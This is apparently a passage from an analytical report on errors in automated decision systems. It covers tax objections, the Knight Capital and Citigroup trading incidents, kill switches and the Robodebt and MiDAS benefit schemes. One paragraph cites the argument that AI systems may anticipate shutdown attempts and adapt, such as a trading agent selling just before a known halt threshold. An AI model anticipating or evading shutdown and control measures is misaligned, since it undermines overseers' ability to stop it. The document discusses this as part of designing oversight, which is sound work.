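The ministry warns that a granted objection doesn't show that the assessment was wrong. Often the taxpayer files her return, or claims an expense, only after the office has issued the assessment. Suppose the office estimates a taxpayer's income at €50,000 because she hasn't filed a return. She objects and sends a return showing €38,000. The office grants the objection, although its estimate was reasonable given what it knew. In other cases, taxpayers object because a test case is before the courts, and the office satisfies them by making the assessment provisional on that point. At the end of 2021, 1.6 million of the 2.6 million unsettled objections were on hold, typically because of such cases.

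Few objections lead to court cases. Taxpayers brought 55,961 cases against tax offices in 2021, equal to 1.9% of the objections settled that year and about 12% of the formal decisions. In North Rhine-Westphalia, new cases fell from 10,358 in 2014 to 6,830 in 2025, though they rose 7% from 2024 to 2025, according to Justiz NRW's *Geschäftsentwicklung der Klagen vor den Finanzgerichten* (2026).

More recent objection figures come from individual states. Hesse settled 331,755 objections in 2025, according to OFD Hessen's *Jahresbericht 2025* (2026). In Bavaria, objections were pending against 335,340 income tax assessments in September 2026, and taxpayers there often face long waits, according to ntv's *Gegen 335.340 Einkommensteuerbescheide laufen Einsprüche* (2026). The two figures aren't comparable, because Hesse's counts objections settled in a year and Bavaria's is a backlog for one tax.

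None of these figures covers automated assessments alone. The national statistics include every kind of decision a tax office makes, such as orders for an audit and refusals to defer a payment, and the ministry has no data on which kinds people challenge or how many decisions offices make. Even for income tax, the Finanzministerium Baden-Württemberg reports that software alone handled only 15.93% of the state's cases in 2024. Automated assessments may well draw fewer objections, because the risk filter lets through the simpler returns, but the published figures are not enough to confirm this. A tax office could find out by recording whether an official had worked on the assessment behind each objection.

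### Who does not object

Some people don't object because they didn't understand the letter. In 2007, the US Taxpayer Advocate Service surveyed people whom the IRS was auditing by post over their claims for a tax credit for low earners. More than a quarter had not realised from the letter that they were under audit, and only about half felt they knew what to do.

Others give up money they are owed. In a 2011 study of math error corrections involving dependants' identification numbers, the same office found that the IRS later reversed at least part of the correction on 55% of the returns. It also estimated that about 40,000 people whose corrections stood were entitled to the money, and that the IRS could have seen this from records it already held. These people had a right to get the assessment cancelled without giving any evidence, so a heavy burden of proof can't explain why they lost the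 money.

Simpler wording can get more people to respond to a letter. Saurabh Bhargava and Dayanand Manoli (2015) sent about 35,000 letters to Californians who seemed to qualify for the same low earners' credit but had not claimed it, even after an earlier reminder. About 14% responded to a dense version of the letter and about 23% to a simpler one, so most people still didn't respond even when the letter was simpler. These people were claiming money, and contesting a decision is probably harder.

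A person may also understand the letter but lack the energy to deal with it. The Dutch government's scientific council argued in 2017, in *Weten is nog geen doen* ("knowing is not yet doing"), that policymakers expect too much of people's capacity to act, and that stress from debt or illness reduces this capacity even in well-educated people. A wrong benefit suspension causes this kind of stress in the person who has to contest it. Parents in the Dutch childcare benefits affair seldom objected.

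People can sensibly leave a small error unchallenged, and many would if objecting to a €40 mistake took two hours. But an operator that makes that mistake 10,000 times has taken €400,000, and it may not receive a single objection.

### How 2,000 errors become a reversal rate of 0.3%

Suppose an agency makes 100,000 automated decisions a year with notice but no human review, and 2% of them, or 2,000, are wrong. If a fifth of the people affected by those errors object, and three quarters of their 400 objections succeed, the agency corrects 300 of the 2,000 errors.

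It therefore leaves 1,700 errors uncorrected, 85% of the total. Of these, 1,600 affect people who never objected and 100 affect people who objected and lost. The agency's 300 reversals out of 100,000 decisions give a reversal rate of 0.3%, so it may report that 99.7% of its decisions stand, although only 98% were correct.

The agency would see the same 0.3% if only 400 decisions had been wrong and everyone affected had objected, so it can't tell the two situations apart from its own statistics. Its reversal rate can also look worse when it corrects more errors. If a clearer notice doubled the share of people who object to 40%, the agency would correct 600 errors instead of 300, and the rate would rise to 0.6%. A manager judged on keeping that rate low would have a reason to bring back the old letter.

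On these figures, the agency would correct 100 more errors if officials decided every objection correctly. It would also correct about 100 more if the share of affected people who object rose from 20% to about 27%, even if officials decided objections no better than they do now.

To estimate the number of errors, the agency has to check decisions that nobody challenged. If officials fully checked 1,000 of the 99,600 undisputed decisions, chosen at random, they would expect to find about 16 errors. Allowing for chance, they might find between 8 and 24, so the agency could estimate that between 800 and 2,400 undisputed decisions were wrong. The range is wide, but even its lower end is more than twice the number of reversals.

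Reversals can also mislead the agency about whom its errors affect. Suppose 1,000 of the errors fall on people who read the language well, of whom 30% object, and 1,000 on people who read it poorly, of whom 10% object. If 75% of objections succeed in both groups, the agency reverses 225 decisions in the first group and 75 in the second. It would conclude that its software is three times as likely to be wrong about the first group, and might assign its reviewers to that group's cases. If developers used the reversals to retrain a learned model, the model could learn the same false pattern.

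### One unexplained tax demand in eleven legal systems

A person who keeps challenging a decision may end up in court against an authority that can't explain it. In 2026, the *Italian Journal of Public Law* published answers to a hypothetical case of this kind under eleven legal systems. Zußner and Wang (2026) cover Austria and China in *Case 5*, and other specialists cover the rest. In the case, a data-mining program trained on historical records flags a Mrs Lupin for possible fraud, and she receives a demand for more tax and a penalty. She argues that her income and the tax she paid were the same as in the previous year. The tax authority can't explain the demand.

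| | Where she goes first | What the court would do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Germany | The tax office, by objection | Order detailed reasons and a calculation, investigate the facts, and set the correct tax |
| France | The tax authority, which has six months to decide | Quash the demand; it has the power to cancel or reduce the tax |
| Austria | The Federal Finance Court | Annul the demand if her argument is correct, establish the facts and decide the tax itself |
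| China | The next higher tax authority, or a court directly | Probably quash the demand |

The program's output would not be enough to justify the decision in any of these four countries, but the courts would respond differently. A German or Austrian court would work out what Mrs Lupin owes, which would end the dispute. A Dutch court would probably annul the decision for lack of reasons, but could then order the tax administration to decide again or let it repair its reasoning while the case continues. Mrs Lupin might therefore win and still receive the same bill, with better reasons. A British court would also quash the demand and leave the authority to decide again.

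The affected person might not learn how the program works. In France, she could see the documents the authority relied on against her, but not the program's source code, because the law protects the investigation of offences. In Germany, she couldn't sue for an explanation without also challenging the demand. In Austria, she couldn't force the authority to explain the program, because the court would replace the decision with its own.

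A penalty is harder for the tax authorities to defend than the tax itself. In France, the authority must always prove that a penalty is justified, whereas the taxpayer must disprove the tax if the authority assessed it on its own initiative, for example because she filed no return. In Germany, an allegation of fraud follows a separate procedure in which the authority must prove its case beyond reasonable doubt, and a flag from the program has no value as evidence. Chinese law requires officials to check a traffic camera's record before they use it to punish a driver, and Wang would expect the same human check before a tax penalty.

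The American contributors are less optimistic and think a federal court is unlikely to consider the tax decision afresh. They rely instead on the IRS's own appeals process, where an official would have to explain the decision or drop it. Their view of the courts seems too pessimistic, since the Tax Court normally decides disputed deficiencies afresh if the taxpayer petitions in time.

These answers are all lawyers' predictions about an invented case, and Zußner, Wang and the other contributors start with a taxpayer who has already decided to challenge her assessment. They also treat her case as a single mistake. In Germany, a court that corrected her tax for one year would not review the other years, and the deadline for challenging those assessments would probably have passed. If the same fault had raised her bills for three years, she could win her case and still recover the money for only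 one.

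## Alerting staff and stopping the system

An objection usually concerns one person's case and reaches the operator weeks after the mistake. So if software repeats a mistake many times a second, the operator's own staff have to notice it and stop the system. At Knight Capital in 2012, staff saw the problem almost at once but did not know what to switch off. At Citigroup in 2022, software produced hundreds of warnings, but the trader who had made the mistake was the first to spot it. Both firms' systems ran on fixed rules.

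### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. Its router split customers' orders (parent orders) into smaller ones (child orders) and sent them to exchanges. In July 2012, Knight was preparing the router for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, which was due to start on 1 August.

Knight meant the new code to replace Power Peg, a function it had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The new code reused the flag (a yes-or-no marker on each order) that had once switched Power Peg on. Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when the parent order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved that counter to another part of the software and did not retest Power Peg. After that, Power Peg would keep sending child orders indefinitely if anything switched it on again.

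Technicians installed the new code in stages from 27 July. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), one technician missed one of the router's eight servers, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a colleague to check. The flag now started the new code on seven servers but Power Peg on the eighth.

From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system at Knight sent staff emails that referred to the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Staff received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and the recipients generally did not read them as they arrived. After the first email, Knight had nearly an hour and a half in which it might have found the fault before losing any money.

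After the market opened, the eighth server processed 212 customer orders that carried the flag. It sent millions of child orders, which led to more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. Another part of Knight's software had recorded that the customer orders were complete but did not pass this to the router.

Senior staff saw large positions building up in an account for trades that Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order. The account had a limit of $2 million. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold short (sold without owning) another $3.15 billion. If these positions grew evenly, they passed $2 million within the first second. Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders, although the US Market Access Rule already required automatic limits.

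The firm's main monitoring tool raised no alerts and could not stop orders. It displayed positions but not limits, so the person watching had to know them already. It also fell behind when trading was heavy and gave inaccurate figures. The account combined positions from several sources, which made it hard to tell which system was producing them.

Technology staff searched for the fault while the router stayed connected to the market. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Undoing a recent change is a common first response to a malfunction, but the SEC found that it made this one worse, because further orders then activated the old Power Peg code on those servers too.

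Knight lost more than $460 million. That averages about $10 million for each of the 45 minutes, but the loss didn't build up steadily, because it also depended on the prices at which Knight got rid of the shares. Knight made up more than half of all trading in 37 stocks while their prices moved by more than 10%, so some other investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones.

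A smaller accident had given Knight a reason to check its controls. In October 2011, a trading desk left test data in use after a weekend exercise and generated automatic quotes from it the following Monday, which cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not consider whether its other systems could send wrong orders. One of its trading groups already had strategies that shut down automatically when losses passed a limit, so the firm knew how to build such a control.

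### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

On a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup's London unit wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The trader typed 58 million into the field for units of a share index instead of the field for dollars. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the basket came to $444 billion.

The trader checked one field to confirm the value. A price feed was down, and the software had filled the gap with a price of minus 1, so the field showed minus 58 million. Leaving the field blank would have been safer. The trader was expecting 58 million and carried on, although other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

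At 8:56, a window appeared with 711 warnings, but only 18 lines were visible without scrolling. The list mixed hard blocks with soft blocks, and the trader overrode all the soft ones with a single click. One soft block concerned the value of the whole basket, but it was at the bottom of the list and showed no amount because of the missing price. A second window showed the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

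The *Final Notice* (2024) from the PRA, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, describes an earlier case of a trader closing such a window. In November 2020, a warning appeared after a software change wrongly put price limits on a basket. The trader had often seen the same warning because of problems with market data, and dismissed it.

Accounts of the 2022 incident give either $196 billion or $189 billion as the amount that reached the algorithm. The larger figure is what left the order entry system, and the smaller is what remained after Citigroup's trading system had refused seven orders. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) sets out the stages:

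| Stage | Orders | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basket the trader entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks at order entry | 58 | $248 billion |
| Passed to the trading system | 291 | $196 billion |
| Refused there because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Sent to the algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended automatically during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
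| Still free to trade | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The last three values do not add up exactly. Citigroup sold only $1.4 billion of shares because the algorithm spread each order over the day and the trader cancelled the rest.

Within six seconds, the trading system raised 284 alerts, one for each order, because each exceeded $25 million. The team that normally watched for these alerts was on scheduled leave. A second team had taken over at 8:48, but its main job was to monitor orders from outside clients, and it did not escalate the alerts. A European share index fell by just over 4% within five minutes. The second team phoned other trading desks and searched the newswires for the cause, although its own monitoring system showed 284 very large orders from one trader.

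A third team watched for disorderly trading across the firm. Its software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team emailed the covering team at 9:31, 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled everything, and followed up four hours later because nobody had replied.

The trader found the mistake at 9:07 while checking whether a colleague had booked something correctly. A risk screen showed a large, fast-growing short position where there should have been a long one. The trader canceled the orders after several attempts, at 9:10:30, about 15 minutes after entering them. Citigroup lost $48 million. If the sales ran at an even pace, roughly a quarter of them took place after the trader noticed the mistake.

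### Giving every alert an owner

Knight's 97 emails went to a group of people, none of whom had the job of acting on them. An alert needs one named person on shift, a deadline for her response, and a second person who gets it if she misses the deadline. An unanswered email about a falling market would then go to someone else within a minute or two instead of waiting four hours.

Citigroup had assigned a team to its alerts, even during the holiday, so assigning staff is not enough. Anyone covering for an absent colleague must know what the alerts mean and have time to read them. An operator can check this by sending a harmless test alert at an awkward moment, such as during a handover on a public holiday, and timing the response.

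The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money. Some had not clearly defined or documented who was responsible for the controls before and after a trade. At some firms, a few staff had to investigate a large volume of alerts about possible market abuse.

EU rules require independent risk staff to monitor trading algorithms alongside the trader in charge. Under ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), the head of a trading desk does not count as independent of the traders on it, nor does an IT department, because it lacks the powers and tools to challenge the traders.

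A lack of alerts can mean that the alerting has failed. In January 2021, Citigroup turned off some redundant checks, and a software bug also turned off its control against duplicate orders. That May, one client's order began to generate about 600 child orders a second. The disabled control produced no alerts, and the exchange was the first to notice, at 14:27. Citigroup's IT staff asked a trading desk for approval and had stopped the order by 14:45, after 1,066,493 child orders. At 600 a second, more than half of these came after the exchange noticed the problem.

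An operator can check that the control works by regularly sending a dummy order that should trigger it, while keeping that order from reaching the market. If no alert appears, staff know that the control is broken. The IT team would also have saved time if it had been allowed to cancel the order before informing the desk.

### Ranking alerts by possible loss

Until at least 2018, Citigroup's staff dealt with order alerts one after another, because the monitoring system did not rank them. In May that year, a client was moving its shares from another bank, so Citigroup had to buy and sell 3,516,027 shares of one company at the closing price. The exchange rejected both orders as too large. Staff saw the rejected purchase, split it in two and got an order for 2 million shares into the closing auction. They did not see the rejected sale until after the auction. The unmatched purchase pushed up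 the price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

Ranking by value would have helped in that case, but the largest order is not always the one that can still cause the largest loss. Suppose one alert concerns an order for €5 million that the system has already suspended, and another concerns a €10,000 order that repeats 50 times a second. Sorting by order size would put the suspended order first, although it can do no more harm for now. The repeating order buys €30 million of shares a minute, and if selling them again costs 1%, the firm loses €300,000 a minute.

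The alerts that Citigroup's software filtered out in 2022 were about orders that the system had already suspended. Individually, they may have looked like the least urgent alerts, but more than 200 suspensions in one trader's basket were strong evidence that something was wrong with the 42 orders still trading. Software should therefore combine alerts with a common source before it ranks or filters them. Staff are less likely to overlook one line reading "one trader, 284 orders, $189 billion" than 284 separate lines, and the single line leaves out little that they need to know.

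The trader's 711 warnings could also have been a single sentence giving the value of the basket. ESMA recommends that staff should have to take an active step to override a soft block, such as re-entering the order's details. A trader who had confused two fields could easily have typed 58 million again, but having to type the $444 billion total would probably have exposed the error.

### Limits that work without a person

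Citigroup's New York desk introduced a hard block on the total value of a basket in 2013, and the limit was $4 billion by the time of the incident. The London desk had no such block, and the FCA concluded that one would have cancelled the whole order. Citigroup added one in London 11 days after the incident.

London had two hard blocks for each share in a basket, one at $2 billion and one at 200 million shares. Together they stopped more than half of the order by value, but the orders that reached the algorithm averaged about $670 million, far below the dollar limit. Another control suspended an order if the share's price moved too far after the order arrived. In March 2020, staff had widened that control's limit from 5% to 15% because the pandemic was making prices jump, and nobody reviewed the new setting for over two years. An operator can avoid this by giving every emergency change an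 expiry date, after which the old limit returns unless someone renews the change.

Even so, automatic controls did far more than people to contain the mistake. They stopped or suspended about $418 billion of the $444 billion, while the two teams on duty did not stop any of it.

Knight's $2 million limit would have worked if it had stopped the router from sending more orders once the account passed it. A simpler check would have compared the shares the router had ordered with the shares customers had asked for. ESMA expects firms to check the running total of child orders against the parent order to catch this kind of loop. The parent order sets the limit, so firms don't have to guess a threshold.

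Such a check should run separately from the software it is meant to stop. Power Peg once had its own counter, but Knight accidentally disabled it when reorganising the code. Many firms in the FCA review ran their checks at an internal gateway, so an order that breached a limit could not leave the firm, whichever program had created it.

### Knowing when to disconnect

The SEC found that Knight's technology staff lacked the clear guidance they needed on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. They therefore had to weigh the obvious downside of cutting off customers against a loss that their monitoring tool could not measure reliably.

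A rough calculation made in advance can settle most such cases. Stopping the system before looking for the cause pays when

p × L × t > C

where p is the chance that the system is really malfunctioning, L is the loss per minute if it is, t is the number of minutes needed to find out, and C is the cost of stopping. With L at Knight's average of $10 million, and assuming that t is ten minutes and C is $1 million, stopping pays whenever p is above 1%. Staff would be right to disconnect the router even if almost all such alarms turned out to be false.

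Staff cannot estimate these numbers under pressure, so the operator should turn them into an instruction. For instance, if a position passes its limit and nobody can name the cause within one minute, the person on shift disconnects the system before looking for the fault. She must be able to do this without asking permission, and managers should not penalise her for a false alarm, because if they do, she will wait for certainty next time.

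Firms can respond to some alerts without using the kill switch. ESMA describes several actions that a firm can link to its alerts in advance: cancelling an order; stopping an algorithm for one share, market or client; stopping the algorithm altogether; or withdrawing from a market. A narrow stop interrupts less trading, but staff have to know where the fault is. Knight's staff didn't know, so they needed a broad stop.

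### What a stop costs

When Knight's router stopped sending orders, the firm still had to get out of $6.65 billion of unwanted positions. A stop can also break up transactions that are safe only as a pair. Citigroup's loss in 2018 came from a purchase without its matching sale, and a kill switch could produce the same result if it cancelled one order in a pair after the other had traded. A firm can reduce this risk by recording which orders belong together, so that staff can see what an emergency stop has left incomplete.

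Disconnecting also harms the broker's customers. If the pension fund in the earlier example has sold 300,000 of its 500,000 shares when its broker disconnects, the fund still holds the other 200,000 and does not know when it can sell them. The broker should tell the fund straight away which orders traded and which it cancelled, because the fund may want to use another broker.

Restarting the system could cause a second incident, because orders may have piled up and prices may have moved during the stop, and all the orders might be released at once. Citigroup's internal auditors warned in June 2018 that weaknesses in its electronic trading could leave the bank unable to effectively monitor the use of its kill switch or the return to business. A restart procedure should specify who approves the restart, what test the system must pass first and which waiting orders are too old to send.

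### Stopping a tax or fraud system

A tax office can stop its system with much less harm than a trading firm can. If software calculates a batch of assessments overnight, the office can compare the results with those of earlier nights before releasing them. Suppose 2% of assessments normally result in more than €1,000 of extra tax, and one night the figure is 6%. A limit of 4% would hold the whole batch until an official had looked at a few cases. A false alarm delays people by a day, which matters little when the average income tax case in Baden-Württemberg takes 50 days.

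The stop has to cover everything that follows from an assessment. If a tax office stops the software after it has sent payment instructions to the bank but before it has printed the letters, money will leave taxpayers' accounts without notice. The office should therefore stop collection first. If payments have already gone through, it should still send the notices about them, with a warning that it is checking the amounts.

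When a bank stops its fraud screening, it must decide how to handle payments in the meantime. In the earlier example of 1,000,000 payments, the model blocked 800 of 1,000 frauds. If the bank approved everything, it would let through those 800 as well, costing about £126,000. If it refused everything, roughly 994,000 more good payments would fail. At £8 each, that is almost £8 million of harm to customers and shops. Approving everything is much cheaper at first, but criminals may soon notice. A better fallback is a short set of written rules for approving small payments and checking identity on large or unusual ones.

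An automatic limit can trigger this fallback. The model in the example blocks about 0.6% of payments. If the share suddenly rises to 3%, a new version of the model may be faulty, or criminals may be using a batch of stolen card numbers. Identity checks are a reasonable response to both, so the bank can act before it knows the cause. The bank could also return to the previous version of the model, but only if staff have tested that version with the current software. Knight made its problem worse by removing its new code.

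Stopping the system is harder when it has already frozen people's money. A kill switch that prevents new freezes doesn't restore benefits that have already stopped. If the same software also processes the documents people send to get their payments restored, switching it off makes them wait longer. An agency therefore needs separate controls for imposing and lifting suspensions. It also needs a rule for existing suspensions, for example that payments resume after three days unless an official has confirmed the suspicion. Some of that money may go to fraudsters, but without such a rule honest claimants would stay without their benefits because of the agency's malfunction.

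### Breeden's speech on AI agents

The usual response to an alert works only if a person can understand what the software is doing in time. Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England questioned whether this is possible with AI agents in *Agents of change*, a speech at a European Central Bank forum in Portugal on 30 June 2026. She said that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that more sophisticated governance and accountability might be necessary (Breeden, 2026). Seers (2026) reported this as a potential shift for the Bank, which had insisted for years that existing frameworks were sufficient.

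Breeden said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. Like Jonathan Hall, she warned that agents could amplify volatility. She said regulators therefore have to ask both whether each firm uses its models properly and whether the financial system as a whole can observe and contain what the agents do.

The speech mentions kill switches only as a subject for research. The simulations in Project Logos, which also involve Germany's central bank, are meant to show which features of an agent's design lead to herding. Breeden suggested that this work could also explore whether markets need guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, to limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. It could also examine whether agents' goals can include public policy objectives.

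She also asked whether banks need systems that let one institution take over another's basic functions during a disruption, as in a programme that Ukraine launched in 2022. She was mainly concerned with cyber attacks, but such systems would also make it easier to switch off a bank's faulty payment software, because customers could pay another way.

### Stopping many firms at once

After Knight's losses, the SEC advocated putting kill switches on trading platforms. *Kill switches may lead to systemic risk, expert warns* soon reported industry experts' concern that this could backfire.

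In the flash crash of 2010, the pause in the E-Mini stopped buyers and sellers alike, and the price began to recover. But when trading systems automatically withdrew from individual shares, sellers had almost nobody to trade with. A kill switch that stopped only AI agents could have the same effect if those agents were placing most of the buy orders. Halting trading for everyone avoids that problem but traps people who urgently need to sell.

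Traders may also rush to sell before a halt they expect. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused the share market for 15 minutes after a fall of 5% and closed it for the day after a fall of 7%. On two of the rule's first four days, the market hit the first limit, reopened, and hit the second within minutes. The authorities then suspended the rule. Wider limits might have worked better, because the small gap between the two left investors little time to sell before the market closed.

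In the presentation *AI and financial stability*, Danielsson (2025), an economist at the London School of Economics, argues that nobody can simply turn off AI systems on which financial institutions depend, because the shutdown might cause more disruption than it prevents. He adds that AI may anticipate attempts to shut it down and adapt to them. A trading agent could do this without resisting its operator, for example by selling after a 6% fall if it had learned that trading stops at 7%.

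Some experimental evidence supports the concern about herding. Central Banking's *AI architecture ‘a source of financial instability’* describes European Central Bank research from May 2026 in which simulated investors chose whether to keep their money in a fund or withdraw it. Agents built on language models and agents that learned by trial and error both amplified distress. The experiment did not cover share trading or establish whether a halt would have helped.

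Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges*, suggest supplying money automatically before halting trading, or instead of halting it. They expect AI to shorten crises from days or weeks to minutes or hours, too fast for officials to meet and agree on a response. A central bank could commit in advance to lend cash or securities once market indicators reached set levels, without waiting for approval. Firms that trusted the commitment would have less reason to sell before others do. They might also take more risk because they expected a rescue, so the proposal includes collateral requirements. The loans would be notify-only decisions made with public money, and the central bank would need limits on them and a way to stop them if a faulty price feed triggered them.

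## Finding and undoing an error repeated across thousands of cases

Switching off a faulty system prevents new mistakes but does not correct the old ones. A trading firm can see the total of its wrong trades because it has to sell the shares. A benefits agency that has demanded money from the wrong people has no such total, because each wrong debt is recorded in a different person's file and looks just like a correct one.

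Officials who calculate benefits by hand make scattered mistakes, such as misreading a payslip or overlooking a letter. Software repeats the same mistake in every case that meets the same conditions. If a faulty rule affects 2% of 500,000 cases, it produces 10,000 wrong decisions.

In principle, this makes the damage easier to repair, because staff who understand the fault can search for all 10,000 cases at once. The people affected can't, because each has only her own letter. The official who handles an objection also sees only one file and can settle it by correcting one debt.

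Benefit authorities in Australia, Michigan and the UK each repeated a single error thousands of times. Their systems ran on fixed rules, and in the UK staff also took part in every decision.

### Robodebt's averaging error

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's income figures covered longer periods, often a whole year. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, a Federal Court judgment (Beach, 2026), explains that between July 2015 and November 2019 the Robodebt scheme estimated fortnightly income by spreading the tax office's figure evenly over the period it covered. The software then compared this estimate with the income the person had reported.

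Suppose a woman earns 2,000 Australian dollars a fortnight for the first half of a year, then loses her job and receives benefits for the second half. She truthfully reports that she earned nothing while on benefits.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits | Whole year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What she earned | $2,000 each | $0 each | $26,000 |
| What averaging credits to her | $1,000 each | $1,000 each | $26,000 |

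The yearly total is right, but averaging moves $13,000 into the months when she had no income. Suppose a simplified benefit pays $550 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. An income of $1,000 a fortnight would reduce it by $450, so the software calculates an overpayment of $5,850 over 13 fortnights, although she owes nothing.

Averaging is accurate for someone who earns the same amount all year. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report on the method for a royal commission, explains in Austaxpolicy that people without standard full-time hours are unlikely to have steady earnings, especially students, because the academic year doesn't match the tax year. The method was therefore least reliable for the people most likely to claim benefits for part of a year. Officials had previously used averaging only "relatively seldom", usually with the recipient's agreement and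 alongside other information, according to the royal commission's report as quoted by the legal magazine LSJ.

The department asked each person to explain the discrepancy and set a debt if they didn't supply enough information. It could then recover the money from their later benefits, tax refund or bank account. The scheme began with 866,857 possible overpayments from the three tax years up to 2012–13, according to extracts from the royal commission's report that Self-Employed Australia reposted. Someone who had worked casually in 2010 might therefore need payslips from at least five years earlier, perhaps from an employer that had closed.

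According to Beach, the government asserted unlawful debts of at least $1.763 billion against about 433,000 people. It recovered about $751 million from about 381,000 of them. Almost nine in ten of those with an unlawful debt therefore paid at least part of it, so a high collection rate is poor evidence that debts are correct.

### Five years of unheeded warnings

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the department responsible for social security policy advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. A proposal that went to the cabinet in March 2015 did not mention legal risks and stated that no new legislation was necessary.

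Bill Shorten, then the minister responsible for government services, told parliament that the tribunal that heard benefit appeals had questioned averaging in a series of decisions beginning in 2016 (Shorten, in *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*). Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal, ruled averaging unlawful in March 2017 and four more times that year. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that these hearings were private and that the tribunal did not publish the decisions. Other people with the same kind of debt therefore could not read the rulings that would have cancelled theirs.

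The department received the rulings, but it could comply with each one by correcting a single debt. The official who ran its internal reviews admitted that she had never read a key 2017 ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, five years after the lawyers' advice and 32 months after Carney's first ruling.

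An ombudsman can also miss the shared cause of separate complaints. In February 2021, two decisions by the same tribunal revealed another fault in how the Australian benefits agency had divided people's income between periods, under a provision in force from 2003 to 2020. People began to complain about delayed reviews, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated these complaints one by one for almost two years. The agency did not mention the legal problem behind the delays until January 2023.

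### How Australia repaid the money

In 2020, the government decided to reduce to zero every debt it had raised wholly or partly through averaging, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. It agreed to repay the $751 million, according to a timeline in The Conversation. Under a court settlement approved in 2021, it paid a further $112 million for interest and legal costs, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*.

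The royal commission then uncovered documents about what officials had known, and people affected by the scheme reopened the case. In September 2025, the government agreed to pay another $475 million in compensation, which the Federal Court approved in June 2026. Most people who had repaid money can take a fixed $1,750 without giving evidence. Those who never paid can get $1,000 if they show that the debt harmed them, and anyone with larger losses can ask for an individual assessment instead. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the fixed payments are due between October 2026 and March 2027 and the others start in mid-2028, so someone who received a false debt in 2016 may wait 12 years for full compensation.

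### How MiDAS turned silence into fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MiDAS that treated discrepancies as fraud, whereas Robodebt treated them as debts. The agency used MiDAS this way from October 2013 to August 2015. According to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, MiDAS searched claimants' records for inconsistencies, automatically determined whether they had committed fraud and started collection.

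One source of false discrepancies was the averaging of earnings, as in Australia, but over a shorter period. Suppose a man earns $1,300 a week for the first five weeks of a quarter, loses his job and claims benefits for the other eight. His employer reports $6,500 for the quarter. Averaged over 13 weeks, that is $500 a week, so he appears to have worked through all eight weeks of his claim.

MiDAS then issued a multiple-choice questionnaire. Its logic trees, which are chains of written conditions, led to a finding of fraud if the claimant gave certain answers or didn't return the questionnaire, according to Justia's summary of the appeal ruling in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). The agency sent many questionnaires to claimants' online accounts and gave them ten days to reply. People who had found work had little reason to open those accounts. InsuranceNewsNet's *'No remedy' for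 unemployed falsely accused by Michigan's fraud system* reports that the state also ran MiDAS on claims from up to six years before its launch. Some questions therefore concerned benefits that a person had stopped receiving long before.

Fraud requires intent, and an unopened message is not evidence of it. The fraud finding still carried a 400% penalty, according to a document published by the Maryland General Assembly, so an alleged overpayment of $1,000 became a demand for $5,000. The agency could take the money from wages and tax refunds. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that, according to the state auditor, the agency failed to notify accused people properly in 2014, so they could not appeal in time.

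### Michigan's own error rates

The figure most often quoted for MiDAS is an error rate of 93%. It comes from a review in 2016, in which the state re-examined 22,427 of 53,633 cases and found no fraud in 20,965, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). A fuller count appeared the next year in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

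| | Software alone | Software, then an investigator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fraud findings reviewed | 40,195 | 22,589 |
| Share reversed | 85% | 44% |
| Approximate number reversed | 34,200 | 9,900 |

A reversed fraud finding doesn't always mean that the person owed nothing. In most of the reversals, the state concluded that the person had received too much but had not intended to deceive, so the mistake was the accusation and the penalty.

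The gap between 85% and 44% suggests that investigators helped, though the cases that reached them may have differed from the rest. They also passed on many of the software's errors. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that by May 2017 the agency had reversed 6,872 findings involving staff, and it traced 72% of them to averaging wages over a quarter. An investigator who looked at the same averaged wages would see the same false discrepancy.

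In another 15% of the reversals, the agency had contacted the claimant and learned something new. In 7.5%, the information had reached the agency after the decision, and nobody had gone back to the case.

### The UK child benefit suspensions

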